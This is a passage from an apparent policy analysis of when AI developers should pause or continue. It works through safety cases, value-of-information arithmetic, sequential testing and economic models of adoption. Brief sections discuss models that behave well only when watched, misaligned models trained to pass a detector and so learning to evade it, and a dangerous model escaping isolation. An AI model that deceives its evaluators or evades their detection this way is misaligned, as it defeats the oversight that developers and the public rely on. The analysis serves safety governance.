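Opponents say that if development continues while results are favourable, it could pass the dangerous level before it stops. Nobody knows exactly which capabilities are dangerous, and getting thousands of employees, several companies and perhaps several governments to stop would take time. Supporters reply that each round of testing reduces the uncertainty, and that the trigger for a pause can be set well below the dangerous level. If a pause takes six months to arrange and capabilities double every four months, the trigger has to be at about a third of the dangerous level, and lower still to allow for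 errors in the tests.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al.) argues that a developer of high-risk AI should have to show that it is keeping risks below limits set by regulators, and that a "mere absence of clear evidence of danger" isn't enough. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

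A limit of 1 in 100,000 is the break-even risk when the loss is about 100,000 times the gain. In the running example, a single clean result could lower a 10% prior to that limit only if the test caught at least 99.992% of dangerous models. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to run the test on about 37,000 known dangerous models without a miss.

Wasil and co-authors don't expect behavioural tests to be enough on their own, so they also want evidence about the model's internal workings. For example, a developer might have to pick out an unknown number of deceptive models from a group of 100, using only cases in which all 100 give identical answers. A developer that succeeded would have a way to detect models that behave well only because they are being watched. They also count evidence about training, security, the company's safety culture and its plans for emergencies.

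Critics object that requiring developers to prove their models safe would, taken literally, be a ban, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for a powerful model would look like. *Affirmative safety* itself acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and that formal guarantees for advanced models were rare. Defenders reply that developers would owe evidence, not proof, and that regulators could accept many kinds. But if the evidence is only that a thorough search found no problems, the developer is still relying on a clean test result.

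Each side is right at a different limit. With present tests, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would stop any model with a 10% prior, whereas one good test could meet a limit of 4.8%. The burden of proof determines what happens when there is no evidence. Whether the rule amounts to a ban depends more on the limit, which determines how much evidence is enough.

A government could also raise the burden gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government before large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps obtain approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. It argues that the extra work would be small because companies already assess risks when they plan a run. That is plausible for notification and sharing an assessment, but approval could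 be a much greater burden because the regulator might refuse.

### Safety cases

A developer that has to justify going on can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers now also use it for cars, military aircraft, medical systems and high-rise buildings.

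The argument starts with one overall claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe". The developer lists the events that could make it false and divides each into smaller claims, until every claim is specific enough for evidence to support it. The argument must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed safety case for AI that went directly from test evidence to the claim that a model "poses no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack. It didn't explain why the model's poor results on those tests meant it couldn't carry out such an attack in reality.

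Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for advanced AI usually begin after development, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made choices throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm, and tests are only one part of the safety case. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

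The proposed case would cover the whole life of the system. For chemical and biological weapons, the developer would begin with the training data, from which it can't completely remove relevant knowledge. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, record that this training is imperfect, add further safeguards and state what risk remains. A named person would have to decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

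Evidence of this kind can lower the estimate of the risk that remains after a clean result. If careful choices during training halved the prior from 10% to 5%, a clean result on the example's test would leave a risk of 1.2% instead of 2.4%. Better training data might also prevent faults that no test could find. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because aircraft engineers have long experience of how their designs fail, while AI developers often can't say how much a particular choice reduces the risk. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries may not work well for advanced AI, and that AI still lacks the settled standards those industries rely on.

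They also object to a separate safety case for each stage, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. A developer that tests in stages could keep a single case and revise it before each decision. If an alarm during internal use then counted against an argument made before training, the developer would have to revise that argument before seeking approval for release.

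British safety regulation also requires risks to be made "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a developer can stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This can delay a step that already passes the break-even test. In the running example, continuing after a clean result is worth about 0.5. A new safeguard that halved the remaining 2.4% risk would add about 0.25, so a developer that could install it at a cost of 0.1 should do so before continuing.

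## Working out whether another test is worth the delay

A test is useful only if its result might change what the developer does next, because testing, unlike adding a safeguard, doesn't itself make a model safer. The developer has to weigh the benefit of testing against the downsides of waiting.

### What a result is worth

The value of information is the expected value of deciding after seeing a result, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. The figures below use the running example's test, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 20.

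If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, a developer that can't run the test should pause, which is worth 0. A developer that can run it continues only after a clean result. Out of 1,000 models, it would continue with 810 safe ones, gaining 810, and 20 dangerous ones, losing 400. The net gain is 410, or 0.41 per model, so the test is worth 0.41.

With a 2% prior probability that a model is dangerous and no further test, the developer would proceed, for an expected value of 0.58. Deciding after the test raises the expected value to 0.80, a gain of 0.22 per model. Out of 1,000 models, the test would stop 16 dangerous ones, which avoids 320 in harm, and hold back 98 safe ones, which loses 98 in benefits.

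| Prior | Best choice without a test | Value of that choice | Value of deciding after the test | Value of the test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Go on | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2% | Go on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4.8% | Either | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10% | Pause | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 30% | Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The test is worth most at the break-even risk, where the developer would otherwise have no reason to prefer either choice. The last column gives the value of a perfect test, which is useful to know before anyone designs one because no real test for this danger can be worth more. At a prior of 0.2%, a developer shouldn't spend more than 0.04 on any test.

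Suppose that each month of testing causes a loss of 0.05, for instance because a rival gains ground. At a 10% prior, the test is worth running if it takes up to about eight months (0.41 / 0.05). At 2%, the limit is a little over four months. METR's usual evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and a two-week delay would cause a loss of only about 0.02.

These limits depend on what is lost by waiting. If waiting only postpones the benefits, and each month of delay makes them worth 1% less, the developer with the 2% prior could wait up to 32 months. The developer with the 10% prior could wait indefinitely, because without the test it would not go ahead at all. After a year, its 0.41 would fall only to 0.36.

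Checking how well a test works can also be worth a delay. A developer that thinks its test is equally likely to catch 80% or 30% of dangerous models has to pause even after a clean result, so the test is worth nothing to it. If it could find out which figure was right, it would have an even chance of having a test worth 0.41. Finding out is therefore worth about 0.2, or four months of delay at the same monthly loss.

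### Tests that are worth nothing on their own

At a prior of 0.2%, even an alarm raises the estimated risk only to 1.6%, so the developer would continue development whatever the test found. It might still have other good reasons to run the test, such as informing the public.

At a prior of 30%, the problem is the reverse, because the developer would stay paused even after a clean result, which leaves a risk of 8.7%. If a second, independent test is also clean, the risk falls to 2.1% and continuing becomes worthwhile. Out of 1,000 models, 567 safe and 12 dangerous ones would pass both tests, so the two tests together are worth 0.567 − 0.24, or about 0.33.

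A developer that judged each test separately would never run the first one, so it should consider what the first result would make possible. It needs the second test only if the first is clean, which happens 69% of the time, so it would run 1.69 tests on average. If delay is counted at 0.05 a month, the pair is worth running when each test takes less than about 3.9 months.

The 0.33 depends on the second test catching dangerous models that the first one missed. If the second test caught only half of them, 30 dangerous models in every 1,000 would pass both tests, along with the 567 safe ones. The remaining risk would be 5.0%, just above break-even, so the pair of tests would be worth nothing.

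### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

These calculations assume that a decision to continue cannot be reversed. If the developer could stop as soon as a bad result arrived, and a dangerous model would do no harm before then, the developer could continue while running the test. Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies.

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) showed that delaying an irreversible step has a value of its own if the decision-maker expects to learn more, which they called quasi-option value or option value. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action.

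Suppose a developer with a 2% prior is deciding whether to publish its weights now or wait three months for the test, at 0.05 a month.

| | Publish now | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| If the developer forgets that it will have a result | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| If it plans to use the result | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Waiting only delays the same gamble if the developer ignores the test result, so acting earlier is better, but waiting is better if the developer plans to use the result. The quasi-option value is the difference between 0.43 and 0.65, which is 0.22. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that a planner who ignores the chance to learn always understates the advantage of waiting. They trace the mistake to the common practice of replacing an uncertain quantity with its average, which gives the wrong answer if the decision-maker can wait until the uncertainty is resolved.

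Waiting isn't always right. If the test took six months, waiting would be worth 0.50 and the developer should publish now, even though it can't take the weights back. The quasi-option value would still be 0.22, but that would be too small to change the decision. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action shouldn't be ruled out just because it is irreversible. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

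*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) derived a similar rule for business investment. A firm should commit to a project only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

A developer that has already calculated the 0.65 shouldn't add a further premium for irreversibility, because that would count the same benefit twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it.

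Pausing can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, as well as its benefits, may be impossible to recover. A company might lose customers or researchers during a pause and never get them back. If waiting three months carried a 10% chance of losing the whole opportunity, the value of waiting would fall from 0.65 to 0.57, slightly below the value of publishing now. Anyone who argues for waiting because going ahead is irreversible should therefore check whether the pause could cause permanent losses too.

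### When expecting to learn favours going on

A test result that arrives after a model is in use can still be useful, even if the developer can't withdraw the model, because the developer may be able to add a safeguard. This differs from Arrow and Fisher's problem, where information is useless to someone who has already gone ahead because there is nothing left to decide.

With the same 10% prior, suppose that a safeguard would make a dangerous model harmless but incur a loss of 1.5, and that a perfect test result will arrive in two months, before any harm could happen. Each month of waiting incurs a loss of 0.05.

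| | Hold back | Go on now |
|---|---|---|
| No result will arrive | 0 | −0.5 |
| A perfect result will arrive in two months | 0.80 | 0.85 |

If no result is coming, going on means either using the safeguard in every case (1 − 1.5) or running the full risk, which is worse, so holding back is better. If a result is coming, a developer that goes on now needs the safeguard only in the one case in ten when the model is dangerous, which gives 1 − 0.15, or 0.85. Holding back until the result arrives gives 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.80. Going on is now the better choice because the developer will learn whether it needs the safeguard.

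Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition under which expecting to learn more favours keeping options open, and showed that this effect can fail. It fails especially when the choice is how far to go, rather than whether to go, and the benefits aren't proportional to the size of the step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than people had recognised, and that it holds if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. The table doesn't meet that condition, because the result adds 0.80 to the value of holding back and 1.35 to the value of going on.

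The argument for continuing because "we'll learn more soon" holds only if the result will arrive before the harm, the safeguard will work on a model already in use, and the developer can pay for it. These conditions may be plausible for a coding assistant running on the company's own servers, but they usually aren't for published weights, because anyone with a copy can remove a safeguard.

### Whether waiting or use teaches more

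So far the result has come from a test that the developer can run while it waits, but some information comes only from taking the step. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "dependent" when it requires the step and "independent" when it doesn't. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medical uses without clearing the forest. The case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information.

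Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental decisions were mostly of the independent kind. They also asked how much development it takes to learn. If a small amount of development reveals everything, the chance to learn is a reason to run a trial but not to go ahead in full.

Economists writing about AI have made opposite assumptions about whether society learns by waiting, and have given opposite advice. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that it does. In its model, many industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would happen after 20 years on average. If it happens, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and it grows as the technology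 becomes more capable. Society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries have switched.

If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance of one falls to 8% after 20 years, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60. The best policy is to let industries switch to the new technology gradually, starting with those where the least damage could occur. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, every industry should have switched after about 40 years.

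Surprisingly, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology instead grows at 3.8% a year. A faster-growing technology can do more damage, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a few decades of delay matter less. Under the paper's formula, the safest industries should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer.

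This caution is extreme partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies are equally good at first, so waiting sacrifices almost no benefit in the early years. A company whose model is already much better than the alternatives would lose more by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman describe their work as a first attempt and say that its conclusions depend on the assumptions. They add that early use might teach society about misuse or might raise the risk, and leave both possibilities for later research.

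Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people or firms using it, so full use is certain to reveal the harm and no use reveals nothing.

If society can stop using the technology after the first period, this favours starting fast. Suppose that each period of full use gains B if the technology is safe and loses L if it is dangerous, and that both periods count equally. Society risks L once but can earn B twice, so it should start when the prior p satisfies:

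p < 2B / (2B + L)

With B at 1 and L at 20, the limit rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. A developer with an 8% prior should therefore continue to learn more, although it would have paused with nothing to learn. With a 10% prior, it should still pause. If the technology would be useful for ten periods, the limit would be 10/30, or 33%.

When society can't go back, the answer is more moderate. Starting with a share x of full use, and moving to full use later if no harm appears, is worth:

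(x + 1) × [(1 − p) × B − p × L] + p × x × (1 − x) × L

The part in square brackets is the value of one period of full use, and the last part is the gain from learning. With probability p × x, the danger exists and is discovered, and society then avoids extending the technology to the remaining share, 1 − x. This gain is zero if nobody uses the technology, because nobody learns about the danger, or if everybody does, because they learn too late to avoid it.

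The table gives the best level of use in the first period under each assumption, as a share of full use. In the last column, waiting reveals 80% of dangers whether or not anyone uses the technology, as a laboratory test might.

| Prior | Nothing to learn | Use teaches, and users can stop | Use teaches, and users can't stop | Waiting teaches, and users can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
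| 4% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| 8% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a prior of 5%, the recommended level of use ranges from full to none across the columns, although the prior, the gain and the loss are the same in each. Two people who disagree about a pause may therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about how to find out more. A recommendation of zero use lasts one period if the developer can learn by waiting, after which it goes ahead unless it has found a problem, but it is permanent if the developer can learn only from use.

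Which assumption fits AI depends on the danger. Evaluators can test whether a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen without giving the public access to it. Gans notes that regulators already test drugs and building materials in advance. He argues that such tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour when millions use it.

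Some model failures also appear mainly in use, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. But being able to stop helps little if the first sign of danger is a catastrophe. Gans's argument is strongest for harms such as misinformation or cheating at school, which people can notice early and partly repair. He also points out that a society prepared to limit such harms has less need to learn about them first.

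### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Real developers learn both as they scale up a technology and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model, in which a firm chooses how far to scale up at each date and can't scale back. The two kinds of learning can interact, for example when a side effect appears only at a large scale and only after a few years.

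The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which rule would do best if each rule faced the kind of firm that is worst for it.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. Below the cap, the firm can choose its own scale and pays no tax.

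The rule works because the firm is keener to proceed than the regulator. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have a reason to be careful, such as a worrying result, and the regulator would want to be careful too if it had seen the same evidence. The firm's wish to go beyond the cap is weak evidence that the regulator should allow it, because the firm would accept risks that the regulator wouldn't. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the speed limit later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the speed limit has this property.

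Suppose a regulator initially puts the risk of danger at 10%, and each month without trouble multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. The possible loss grows relative to the gain with each step.

| Step | Loss if dangerous (gain = 1) | Break-even risk | Quiet months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by a few staff | 5 | 17% | 0 |
| Release to customers | 20 | 4.8% | 8 |
| Publication of the weights | 100 | 1.0% | 23 |

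Staff could start at once, and customers would get access after eight months without an alarm. These are the earliest dates that the break-even risk allows. A regulator that also counted the value of keeping the option to take a step later would often wait longer. If the test in the running example gave an alarm after four months, the risk would rise to about 37% and access would stay limited to staff.

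*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why the cap has to be a hard limit. The worst case for the regulator is a firm that slowly becomes more confident because no disaster has happened yet. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism", and it can make a little learning worse than none.

Suppose the risk is 20%, and the loss from a disaster would be 20 times the gain for the public but only five times for the firm. The firm's break-even risk is 17%, so if it could learn nothing, it would stop. If it learns from quiet months at the same rate as before, its estimate falls to 15% after three months and it goes on. The public would want it to wait 16 months. At 15%, going on gives the public an expected loss of about 2.2 times the gain. The three months of reassuring experience have therefore made the outcome worse, because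 the firm acts too early on an estimate that is correct.

The result is a limited guide to policy. The model has only one firm, so it doesn't cover rivals who ignore the cap. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the firm has scaled up and make it stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They show that the model can also include safety work that makes the technology less dangerous over time, which gives a further reason to go slowly.

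### When only a stronger model would show the danger

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That is an argument for learning by doing. But the lack of harm from one generation of models is good evidence about the next only if the danger would already have appeared.

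Suppose a danger appears only above a certain level of capability, and today's model is below it. Today's model would then behave well whether or not its successor was going to be dangerous, so the developer's 10% estimate for the successor would not change after a year of use without incident, or after a year of waiting and repeating the same tests. If there is instead an even chance that the danger, if it exists, would already show in today's model, no amount of trouble-free use can bring the risk below 5.3%, which is still above break-even.

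A developer in this position can learn about the danger only by studying how such models work or by training a stronger one. Gan observes that a pause temporarily removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but not the danger from models already in use. If nobody studies the models during the pause, the developer will therefore know no more about the danger when the pause ends.

A developer could train a stronger model, keep it isolated and run the example's test on it before anyone uses it for real work. This is the AI equivalent of an exploratory well. With a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous, deciding after the test is worth 0.41, so the trial is worthwhile if its own expected loss is below that. The loss arises only if the model is dangerous and causes harm during the trial, for example by escaping or being stolen, so the expected loss from a dangerous model while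 isolated has to be below 4.1. If an escape would cause the full loss of 20, the isolation has to hold in about four cases out of five.

That standard is easy to meet only because the loss is 20. If the loss were 100, even a clean result on this test wouldn't justify going on, so training the stronger model to test it would add risk with no benefit. The developer would first need a test that caught at least 92% of dangerous models, and would still need isolation good enough to justify running that test.

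## Planning a sequence of tests

A developer that plans to run several tests should decide how to combine the results before running the first one. Otherwise it can test again each time the model fails, and a dangerous model that is tested enough times will probably pass at least once.

### Retesting until the model passes

In the running example, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing the test each time. If the developer repeats the test after every alarm and goes on at the first clean result, the chance that a dangerous model passes within five independent attempts is:

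1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

The table shows how this weakens the rule, starting from the 10% prior.

| Attempts allowed | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Risk among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 67% | Nearly all | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89% | Nearly all | 9.0% |

By the third attempt the risk is above the break-even level of 4.8%. With unlimited attempts every model would pass, and the risk would return to 10%.

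Retesting a model distorts the risk estimate only if the developer discards earlier alarms. Suppose a model sets off four alarms and then passes. Counting only the last result gives a 2.4% probability that the model is dangerous, while counting all five gives about 99% (odds of about 101 to 1). If the developer counts every result, its reason for stopping when it did doesn't affect the estimate. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) calls this the Stopping Rule Principle, which holds for Bayesian estimates whose prior was fixed beforehand.

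A developer might instead scrap the failed model and train another. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers a case where 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model (one with the wrong goals) and a test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards each failure and tries another idea at random, the model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

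Training a model to pass the test would probably be much worse. The essay assumes that a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, so training would teach it to avoid detection, and the chance that the model is aligned would stay at about 10%. The essay describes this part as intuition, not mathematics.

One commenter objected that the ideas may succeed or fail together. In the running example, a new model with an independent 10% risk would have a 2.4% risk after passing, however many models the developer had scrapped before it. But if the new model is certain to share any fault in the old one, the risk after an alarm on the old model and a clean result on the new one is 16%, the same as if the developer had retested the old model. A developer that starts again therefore has to change whatever might have caused the alarm.

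### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University wanted a cheaper way to check the quality of manufactured goods, and worked out how to combine results one at a time. In their method, after examining each item, the inspector accepts the batch, rejects it or examines another item.

To apply the method to a model, the developer first chooses how often it is willing to make each mistake. Say it allows a 1% chance of passing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of halting a safe one. It then multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far and compares the product with two limits:

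Stop when the product reaches (1 − 0.01) / 0.10 = 9.9

Go on when the product falls to 0.01 / (1 − 0.10) = 0.0111

The lower limit is 1/90. A safe model is at least 90 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce any given series of results that reaches this limit, so even if every safe model reached the limit, at most about one in 90 dangerous models would.

In the example, an alarm multiplies the product by 8, and a clean result multiplies it by 0.222. Three clean results in a row bring it to 0.0110, just low enough to continue development. Two alarms bring it to 64, which stops the work. A single alarm brings it to 8, so the developer has to keep testing and needs five clean results instead of three to continue development.

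The next table compares this plan with three simpler ones.

| Plan | Dangerous models passed | Safe models halted | Average tests, dangerous model | Average tests, safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on after any clean result in five | 67% | Almost none | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Stop after any alarm in five | 0.03% | 41% | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Always run five, stop if two or more are alarms | 0.7% | 8% | 5 | 5 |
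| Wald's test | 0.9% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Stopping at any alarm has the opposite problem to retesting until a pass. It catches almost every dangerous model, but it also halts two in five safe models. Wald's test keeps both error rates within their limits and usually finishes sooner than a fixed set of five tests. It has no maximum length, though fewer than 2% of models would still be undecided after eight tests. The developer should still set a maximum and write down what happens to a model that reaches it.

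Wald's limits don't depend on the prior, which helps when people disagree about it. But the developer still has to choose error rates that suit the stakes. With a 10% prior, one clean result is enough to bring the risk down to the example's break-even level, and three bring it down to about 0.1%, far below that level. Requiring three makes sense if the loss is about 800 times the gain.

The calculation also assumes that the test results are independent of each other among dangerous models and among safe ones. If the second and third tests just repeat the first, three clean results count as one, the product stays at 0.22 and the developer should keep testing. No plan can meet both error limits if more than 1.1% of dangerous models look exactly like safe ones in every test, because any plan that passes 90% of safe models will also pass 90% of those dangerous ones.

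### Whether to hold or continue between results

Few people would dispute what to do after two alarms, but they disagree about what the developer should do while the results are inconclusive. Under an adverse-only rule, the developer continues work until the results reach the upper limit, whereas under a favourable-evidence rule it pauses until they reach the lower one. Two developers following different rules could therefore run identical tests, agree on every number and still behave differently for months.

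If each test takes half a month, a developer that continues during testing will work with a dangerous model for about 1.3 months on average before the results are conclusive. A developer that pauses until then will delay a safe model by about two months.

Which is worse depends on how quickly a dangerous model would do harm. Suppose again that each month of delay causes a loss of 0.05 and that the disaster would cause a loss of 20. If the current risk is p, and a dangerous model has a chance h of causing the disaster in any month, the developer should hold when:

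h > 0.05 / (20 × p)

| Results so far | Product | Risk | Wald's test | Hold if the monthly chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | Undecided | 2.5% |
| One clean | 0.22 | 2.4% | Undecided | 10% |
| Two clean | 0.05 | 0.5% | Undecided | 46% |
| Three clean | 0.011 | 0.1% | Go on | Not needed |
| One alarm, one clean | 1.8 | 16% | Undecided | 1.5% |
| One alarm | 8 | 47% | Undecided | 0.5% |
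| Two alarms | 64 | 88% | Stop | Not needed |

If h is 2%, the developer should continue while waiting for the first result, hold after an alarm, and keep holding if the next result is clean. A rule that always holds or always continues would get some of these cases wrong. Wald's test also classifies a model with a 47% risk as "undecided", which someone could easily mistake for permission to continue.

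The comparison works only if the developer can stop the activity when a bad result arrives. A developer can interrupt a training run, but it can't take back a model's weights once they are published, so it has to finish the tests before publishing them.

### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Medical researchers face the same temptation to stop at a convenient moment. They often look at a trial's results several times before it ends, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for a benefit. If a drug does nothing, a test with a 5% false-positive rate has about a 14% chance of wrongly showing an effect at least once over five equally spaced looks at the growing data.

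Statisticians have proposed several ways to bring the total back to 5%. Each sets a threshold that the p-value must meet at each look. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
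| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 | About 0.05 |

Pocock's method makes early stopping fairly easy, but a trial that runs to the end and gets a p-value of 0.03 fails, even though it would have succeeded without the early looks. O'Brien and Fleming's method avoids this by allowing almost no early stopping. Haybittle and Peto's is the simplest to explain, because it stops a trial early only if the evidence is overwhelming.

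Pocock's method requires researchers to fix the number and spacing of looks at the data beforehand. Lan and DeMets later removed that requirement with a "spending function", which sets how much of the permitted error may be used by each point in the trial. An AI developer could divide its permitted 1% chance of passing a dangerous model in the same way, for example by allowing 0.2% for decisions before release and 0.8% for the release decision itself. It could then add an unplanned test during internal use, as long as the total chance of error before release stayed within the 0.2%.

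The shape of these boundaries doesn't apply directly to AI development. A trial tests the same hypothesis at every interim analysis, and its limits become less strict as data accumulate. Each stage of AI development involves a different decision with higher stakes than the last, so evidence requirements should usually become stricter towards release.

Trials also commonly stop for harm on weaker evidence than they require for benefit. Patients in the trial bear the harm while researchers wait for certainty, and nobody needs firm proof that a new drug is dangerous to stop giving it. Stopping early for benefit, by contrast, can put a drug into wide use while the evidence is still thin. It also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

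Much the same is true of AI models. Halting by mistake delays development, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. Wald's error rates of 1% and 10% already reflect this asymmetry, but a developer should require stronger evidence before halting if the pause would itself be dangerous.

A posterior that counts all the data is correct however often anyone looks at the results, so a strict Bayesian would consider these corrections unnecessary. A regulator that doesn't trust the developer's prior may still want them, because they limit how often a procedure will pass a dangerous model.

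### Bostrom's model of repeated tests

Wald's method assumes that a model is either dangerous or safe and does not change between tests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* relaxes both assumptions. Bostrom imagines an extremely advanced system that exists but has not been launched. Its initial chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and safety researchers gradually reduce it. Each time they cut the remaining risk by 20%, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

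The effect of one test is easiest to see with the risk held fixed. The average of the seven levels is 50%. Half of all systems would pass, and the safer ones pass more often, so a pass makes the low levels more likely. The average after a pass is:

(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95 + … + 0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.95 + … + 0.01) = 19.6%

Failing the first test raises the average risk to 80.4%. After one pass the average is 19.6%, and a second pass would lower it to 12.2% and a third to 9.1%. Each further pass lowers the average by less because a system with a 20% risk passes four times in five, so a few passes can't distinguish it well from one with a 5% risk. Bostrom describes his tests as better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible".

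He then calculated when to launch, first with one fixed pause and no tests, then with a policy that responds to results. He repeated this for eight scenarios, four of which appear below. They differ in how long researchers have to prepare before the system exists and in how fast safety improves after an initial burst of progress, which lasts about 16 months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports these averages:

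| Years to prepare | Later cut in risk per year | Wait without tests | Wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

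Across the eight scenarios, testing changed the average wait by between −2 and +2 years and the average risk at launch by between −3.6 and +1.5 percentage points. Expected utility rose in all eight. In the second row, average risk went up, but expected utility still rose because systems that kept passing could launch years earlier.

The main effect of the tests is to make the wait depend on how risky the system is, which an average wait doesn't show. In the first row, the developer without tests waits 3.9 years whatever the system's initial risk. With tests, it waits an average of 1.4 years if that risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Bostrom concludes that a developer facing this kind of uncertainty should choose a policy rather than a fixed launch date.

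His conclusion depends less on his assumptions than his numbers do. If testing has no downside, a policy can ignore the results and launch on the best fixed date, so the best policy does at least as well as that date. The lengths of the waits depend on his assumptions, including an average initial risk of 50% and a measure of value that counts only people now alive. A launch risk of 17% or 21% would be far above the limit in the running example.

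The gains are small partly because his tests are rare. In the first row, researchers would run the first three tests after about two, seven and 20 months, but the fourth only after six years, because safety is improving slowly by then. Bostrom acknowledges that the tests are infrequent and weak, and that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

### Where to place the tests

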